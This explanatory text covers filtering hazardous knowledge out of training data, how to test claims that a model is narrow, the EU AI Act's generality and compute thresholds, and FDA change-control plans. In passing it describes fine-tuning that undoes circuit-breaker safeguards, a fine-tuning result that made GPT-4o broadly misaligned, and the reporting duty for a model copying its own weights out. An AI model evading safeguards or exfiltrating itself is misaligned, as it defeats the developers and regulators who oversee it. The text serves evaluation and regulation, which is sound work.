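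The filtered models were also hard to retrain on the forbidden subject. Earlier safeguards, added after the main training, usually fail within a few hundred steps of such fine-tuning, but the filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. Even fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes hazardous text, but the same fine-tuning did not affect the filtered models. This is probably because circuit breaking only hides knowledge the model still has, while filtering keeps the model from learning it.

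O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is not many, since anyone who can fine-tune a model could easily run more. They think good training text on the subject may be harder to get than computing power.

A more basic limit is that users can supply the missing knowledge in the model's input. The team had another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, then tested its own models with and without the abstract that contained the answer. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract, so they could still use facts they lacked, and a search tool could supply those facts just as easily. Adding circuit breaking made the models worse at using such passages, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together. A company that controls access to its model could make use of this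 limit by connecting the model to a restricted library only for trusted users.

Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for tendencies. When other researchers filtered out toxic text, the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, while a tendency such as toxicity does not depend on precise knowledge. Filtering out facts would probably not prevent emergent misalignment, then. The experiments also used fairly weak, text-only models, so they do not show how well filtering would work on leading models.

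### Checking a claim of narrowness

An assessor would first have to test what the system can do now, particularly outside its intended domain. A coding model's high score on Python doesn't show whether it has forgotten chemistry. The assessor would also have to interpret low scores carefully, because a model may fail one format of question and pass another.

The next check is how the system responds to fine-tuning. Suppose a coding model scores 25% on a four-option chemistry test, no better than guessing. The assessor trains a copy on 500 chemistry examples, and its score rises to 70%. A new network of the same size, trained only on code, reaches just 30% after the same examples. The first model probably still had most of its chemistry knowledge, but the test did not reveal it. For similar reasons, Michaud and colleagues kept retraining too short for a network to learn the skill from scratch.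 The assessor should try both ordinary fine-tuning and deliberate attempts to restore a skill, since circuit breaking failed under both. Passing shows only that the system stays narrow under the amount of retraining the assessor tried.

Finally, the assessor has to test the system with the documents, search engines and other models it can use. To test a claim that a system cannot help with some subject, the assessor should give it passages about that subject, because the filtered models could use information they were given even if they had never learned it. If the operator later connects a new tool, the assessor has to repeat these tests even though the weights have not changed.

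## The EU AI Act and US medical-device rules: generality and continued learning in law

The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. It puts special duties on companies that supply general-purpose models, so its drafters needed a test to separate these models from narrow ones. US medical-device law has a problem with continued learning, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises a particular version of a device, and software that keeps learning soon differs from that version.

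### From "general purpose" to "significant generality"

The first draft of the Act, in 2021, assessed an AI system by its intended purpose. This works for a program that sorts job applications, but a large language model has no single purpose. EU governments therefore added a separate category, which by December 2022 covered systems that the provider intended to perform "generally applicable functions such as image and speech recognition", and that people could use in many contexts and build into many other systems.

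Triguero, Molina and colleagues (2023) report in *General Purpose Artificial Intelligence Systems (GPAIS)* that this wording has been heavily criticised because it would cover a simple image recogniser. A program that only labels photographs performs a single task, but it is general in where people use it, since it may be useful in a factory, in a hospital and on a phone.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, proposed that a general-purpose system must also be able to serve several purposes, both intended and unintended. It kept image and speech recognition in its list of examples, so the boundary was still unclear. *A Proposal for a Definition of General Purpose Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Gutierrez, Aguirre and colleagues, 2022) dropped the list and defined a general-purpose system as one that can accomplish, or be adapted to accomplish,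 a range of distinct tasks, including some it was not intentionally and specifically trained for. A voice assistant assembled from any number of single-task programs would not qualify.

The phrase about adaptation is the weak point of that proposal, since a developer can retrain almost any neural network for another task. Triguero and colleagues describe a later version that removed the phrase for this reason and required the tasks to be valuable.

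Article 3(63) of the final Act counts an AI model as general-purpose if it shows "significant generality", if it can do many different tasks competently, and if other companies can integrate it into a variety of systems. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market.

This wording no longer requires that the model be able to do any task it wasn't trained for. It tests breadth and a minimum level of skill, but not flexibility. In the earlier invented example, the broad System B fits the final definition better than System C, the fast learner. System C would have fit the proposal by Gutierrez and colleagues better than it fits the final definition.

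### Closed-world and open-world systems

Triguero and colleagues distinguish between closed-world and open-world systems, which the legal definitions do not. In a closed world, a system only ever faces the tasks it had data for during training, and its developers would have to retrain the whole system to add another. In an open world, new tasks arise later, often with very little data, and the system has to draw on what it has already learned. A network that plays only 50 known video games is a closed-world system, while a chatbot is an open-world one because its users keep making new kinds of requests.

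The distinction between closed-world and open-world systems matters most for audits. An auditor can work through the full list of a closed-world system's tasks, even if it is long, but many of an open-world system's tasks aren't known yet. Its performance on those tasks is hard to predict, even with valid tests for the known ones. Triguero and colleagues also point out that a system may fail at a new task without any sign of failure, for example when a language model confidently states something false.

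Article 3(63) puts closed-world and open-world models in one category as long as the range of tasks is wide. If the Act distinguished between them, regulators could accept a complete set of task tests for closed-world models and require continued monitoring for open-world ones. But the distinction would be hard to enforce, because it depends on which tasks people expect the system to meet. A company could describe its model as closed-world and then sell it to customers who type whatever they like.

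### The Commission's test, step by step

"Significant generality" is not something a company can look up. The European Commission, which enforces this part of the Act, explains how it will decide in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). It considers a full list of required abilities and tasks unfeasible, so it begins with two facts that are easier to check:

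1. Did training take more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs?
2. Can the model generate language, as text or speech, or turn text into images or video?
3. If both answers are yes, the model is probably general-purpose, unless it can competently perform only a narrow set of tasks.
4. If either answer is no, the model is probably not general-purpose, unless it is exceptionally broad anyway.

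The Commission treats language as special because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. It acknowledges that image and video models usually have a narrower range, but includes them because they can produce many kinds of pictures.

Most of its worked examples are models that used ten times the compute in step 1 and still do not count.

| Model in the Commission's examples | Training compute (FLOP) | Meets the indicator? | General-purpose? |
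|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on a broad range of text | 10²⁴ | Yes | Likely |
| Trained on text, but unable to do a wide range of tasks | 10²² | No | No |
| Transcribes speech | 10²⁴ | Yes | No |
| Generates music and sung lyrics | 10²⁴ | Yes | No |
| Increases the resolution of images | 10²⁴ | Yes | No |
| Plays chess or video games | 10²⁴ | No, because of its outputs | No |
| Models the weather | 10²⁴ | No, because of its outputs | No |

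The Commission's conclusions assume that the specialised models can do nothing else. The image-enlarging example is odd, since enlarging a picture is not turning text into one, but the Commission reaches the same answer either way. AlphaZero would be outside the category no matter how much computing power DeepMind used to build it.

The compute figure combines a model's size with the amount of data it learned from. For language models, a common approximation is

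training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which took roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP and puts it above the compute threshold. The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained to lack knowledge of biological threats are below the threshold, at about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP for 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens.

Those models would have exceeded the threshold in the Commission's first draft. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two texts, gives that threshold as 10²². The Commission says it raised the number because the models below 10²³ in its examples were research models from academic groups and nonprofits, which it did not consider representative of what the Act should cover. So the threshold reflects a judgement about whom to regulate as well as where generality begins.

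Another law firm commentary, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), objects that "significant generality" is still undefined, so companies near the boundary have to assess themselves. The guidelines also aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### The presumption of systemic risk

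The Act has a stricter category for general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning possible large-scale harm that comes specifically from the capabilities of the most advanced models. It presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, 100 times the figure for generality.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching this threshold, or of learning that it will. Since companies plan their computing before a large training run, the Commission expects them to estimate the total in advance. The estimate may be off by up to 30%. A company that estimates 9 × 10²⁴ could actually use 1.17 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold, and it has to keep monitoring its total.

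The provider can use actual or forecast test results to argue that its model is less capable than expected from its compute. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. Safeguards such as refusals do not exempt the model, because they leave the underlying ability in the weights.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. The criteria, reproduced in Springlex's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the kinds of input and output.

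The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists what follows from each classification.

| Duty | All general-purpose models | Models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities | Yes, with an open-source exemption | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes, with an open-source exemption | Yes |
| Copyright policy and public summary of training content | Yes | Yes |
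| Model evaluation, including adversarial testing | No | Yes |
| Assessing and reducing systemic risks | No | Yes |
| Reporting serious incidents | No | Yes |
| Cybersecurity for the model and its hardware | No | Yes |

The evaluation duty gives legal force to the kind of dangerous-capability testing that OpenAI and other developers already did on their own terms.

### Enforcement since August 2026

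These duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand information, evaluate models itself, require changes or a recall, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The AI Office used the first of these powers within weeks. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates its first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. According to Mondaq, one set of requests covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, though one of its vice-presidents reportedly confirmed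 they included developers of some of the most advanced models. A second set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training content nor joined informal talks.

In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described incidents at AI laboratories as the first test of enforcement. In late November, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Under the Commission's guidelines, providers must report serious cybersecurity breaches, including cases where a model copies its own weights out of the company's systems.

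Requests for information come before any formal proceedings. They also do little to settle the boundary of generality, because nobody doubts that the leading chatbots are general-purpose models. A dispute over a specialised model whose developer says it does only one job, perhaps in chemistry or medicine, would be a harder test.

### How good a stand-in is compute?

Compute is a practical measure because a company can estimate it before training, when no model exists to test, and an official can check the estimate against hardware records. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that training compute indicates a model's capabilities and risks. When the Commission wrote its rules, the AI Office considered benchmarks "too immature" to classify models reliably, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*.

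But the Commission's examples show that compute does not measure breadth, since a chess program and a language model can use the same amount. Breadth depends on the variety of the training tasks and possible outputs, so the Commission needs its second step and its exceptions.

Training compute also doesn't reflect some ways of making a model more capable. If a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, the Commission does not count the compute used to train the large one, though Aguirre's proposal would. The Commission does count the compute used to generate training data that is not public, which closes part of the gap. Improving a model's harness also adds no training compute. When OpenAI let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its reasoning between moves, the model's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games nearly tripled with no further training.

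A fixed threshold also becomes less reliable over time. *Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that training compute grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, if a leading model uses 10²⁵ FLOP, its successor two years later will use 1.6 × 10²⁶, and many ordinary models will have passed 10²⁵. The Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, so the presumption would cover more and more models that do not meet the definition. The Commission can adjust the threshold to prevent this.

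The rule for companies that modify someone else's model relies on compute most heavily. Such a company normally becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The Commission expects a change of this size to alter the model's risks in ways that the original provider could not foresee. For a model trained on 300 billion tokens, like GPT-3, the threshold would be roughly another 100 billion tokens of training. Betley and colleagues made GPT-4o broadly misaligned with 6,000 coding examples, probably a few million tokens, which would count as a minor modification under this threshold.

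Compute is therefore easiest to justify as a way to decide who has to answer further questions. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, similarly accepts compute as an imperfect indicator for now but asks for an alternative based on capabilities. Methods such as ADeLe, which rates what each test question demands, might eventually provide one.

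### Approving changes before they happen

The Commission treats everything a provider does to a general-purpose model after the main training run starts as part of the same model's lifecycle. If the model has systemic risk, the provider must keep assessing it throughout that lifecycle. Medical-device law instead starts from the approval of a finished product. In the United States, a manufacturer normally has to apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness.

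Hospital software that improves with data might benefit from retraining every few months, but a new application each time would be slow and expensive. In December 2022 Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which allows the FDA to approve planned changes along with the device. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan and does not need a new application for later changes that follow it.

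The FDA's guidance for AI software, which it finalised in December 2024, recommends three parts:

- **Description of modifications.** The manufacturer lists the specific changes it intends to make, and says whether they will happen automatically or by hand, and on every device or only at some sites.
- **Modification protocol.** It sets out the data it will use, how it will retrain the software, which tests the new version must pass, and how it will deliver the update and inform users.
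- **Impact assessment.** It weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of the changes in combination.

The changes should keep the device within its intended use. If a new version fails its tests, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release it. Section 515C also lets the FDA require a plan to include labelling, performance requirements, and notification if the device does not work as intended under the plan.

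One of the first examples, from before the law, is Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020. The software shows a user how to move an ultrasound probe to get a usable picture of the heart. In its 2021 action plan for AI software, the FDA highlighted the manufacturer's use of a predetermined change control plan for future modifications. The federal rule for this type of device requires a protocol that identifies how large a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and that gives the measurements, pass marks and methods of analysis for testing changes.

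In an invented example, the manufacturer of a similar device has a plan for retraining its software to work with a second brand of probe. The plan requires a test on 300 new patients. At least 90% of all the images must be good enough for a diagnosis, and at least 85% in each group of patients by age, sex and weight. The retrained version reaches 93% overall but 82% in the heaviest patients, so it fails and the old version stays in use. It would have passed if the plan had set only the overall threshold.

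### The parallel rule in the AI Act

The AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems, which it classifies by their use and not by how general they are. These systems need a conformity assessment, which checks that they meet the Act's requirements, and a new one after any substantial modification. Under Article 43(4) of the Act as adopted in 2024, changes to a system that continues to learn do not count as substantial if the provider specified them at the time of the first assessment. The provider's technical documentation must describe the changes, their effect on performance, and the measures that will keep the system compliant.

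The American plan covers both automatic learning and changes engineers make by hand, while this sentence of the European rule specifically concerns systems that keep learning. Article 15 also requires providers to remove or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs become its later training data. Suppose a program recommends scans mainly for older patients and then learns only from the scans doctors carry out. Its new training data will include few illnesses in younger patients, so it may become even less likely to recommend scans for them.

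The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The 2024 Act placed many AI medical devices in this second group.

### Which kinds of learning fit a plan

A plan works when the manufacturer can specify the change, test its result and limit its effects. Some kinds of learning meet these conditions much better than others.

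| Kind of learning | Does it fit? |
|---|---|
| Retraining on more cases of the same condition | Yes, with a fixed test and pass mark |
| Adjusting to a new scanner | Yes, if the plan names the type of scanner |
| Adjusting to one hospital's patients | Sometimes, if each local version can be tested |
| Detecting a new disease | Normally no, because the intended use changes |
| Learning whatever skills users ask for | No, because nobody can name or test the skills in advance |

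The first three are closed-world learning in Triguero and colleagues' sense, because the system gets better at a task that stays the same. Learning whatever users ask for is open-world learning. The manufacturer of such a system could not complete the description of modifications or choose a pass mark for skills that nobody has thought of.

A manufacturer might propose to fix the tests and leave the changes open, so that a model like SEAL, which updates its own weights, could adopt any update that passed. This would protect the abilities on the test, but an update could still damage others or add a dangerous one. Repeated testing also becomes less reliable. If each harmful update has a 5% chance of passing by luck, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 20 gets through is

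1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

A plan can reduce this risk by limiting the number of updates and testing each one on new patients. Both measures slow learning, and a system that updates after every patient would soon run out of independent test data.

In-context learning is even harder to fit into these rules because it leaves the weights unchanged, so there may be no new version for a manufacturer to test or a regulator to approve. A manufacturer could restrict the examples the model is given, clear its memory after each patient, and test the device with those limits, but the device would then learn very little in use.
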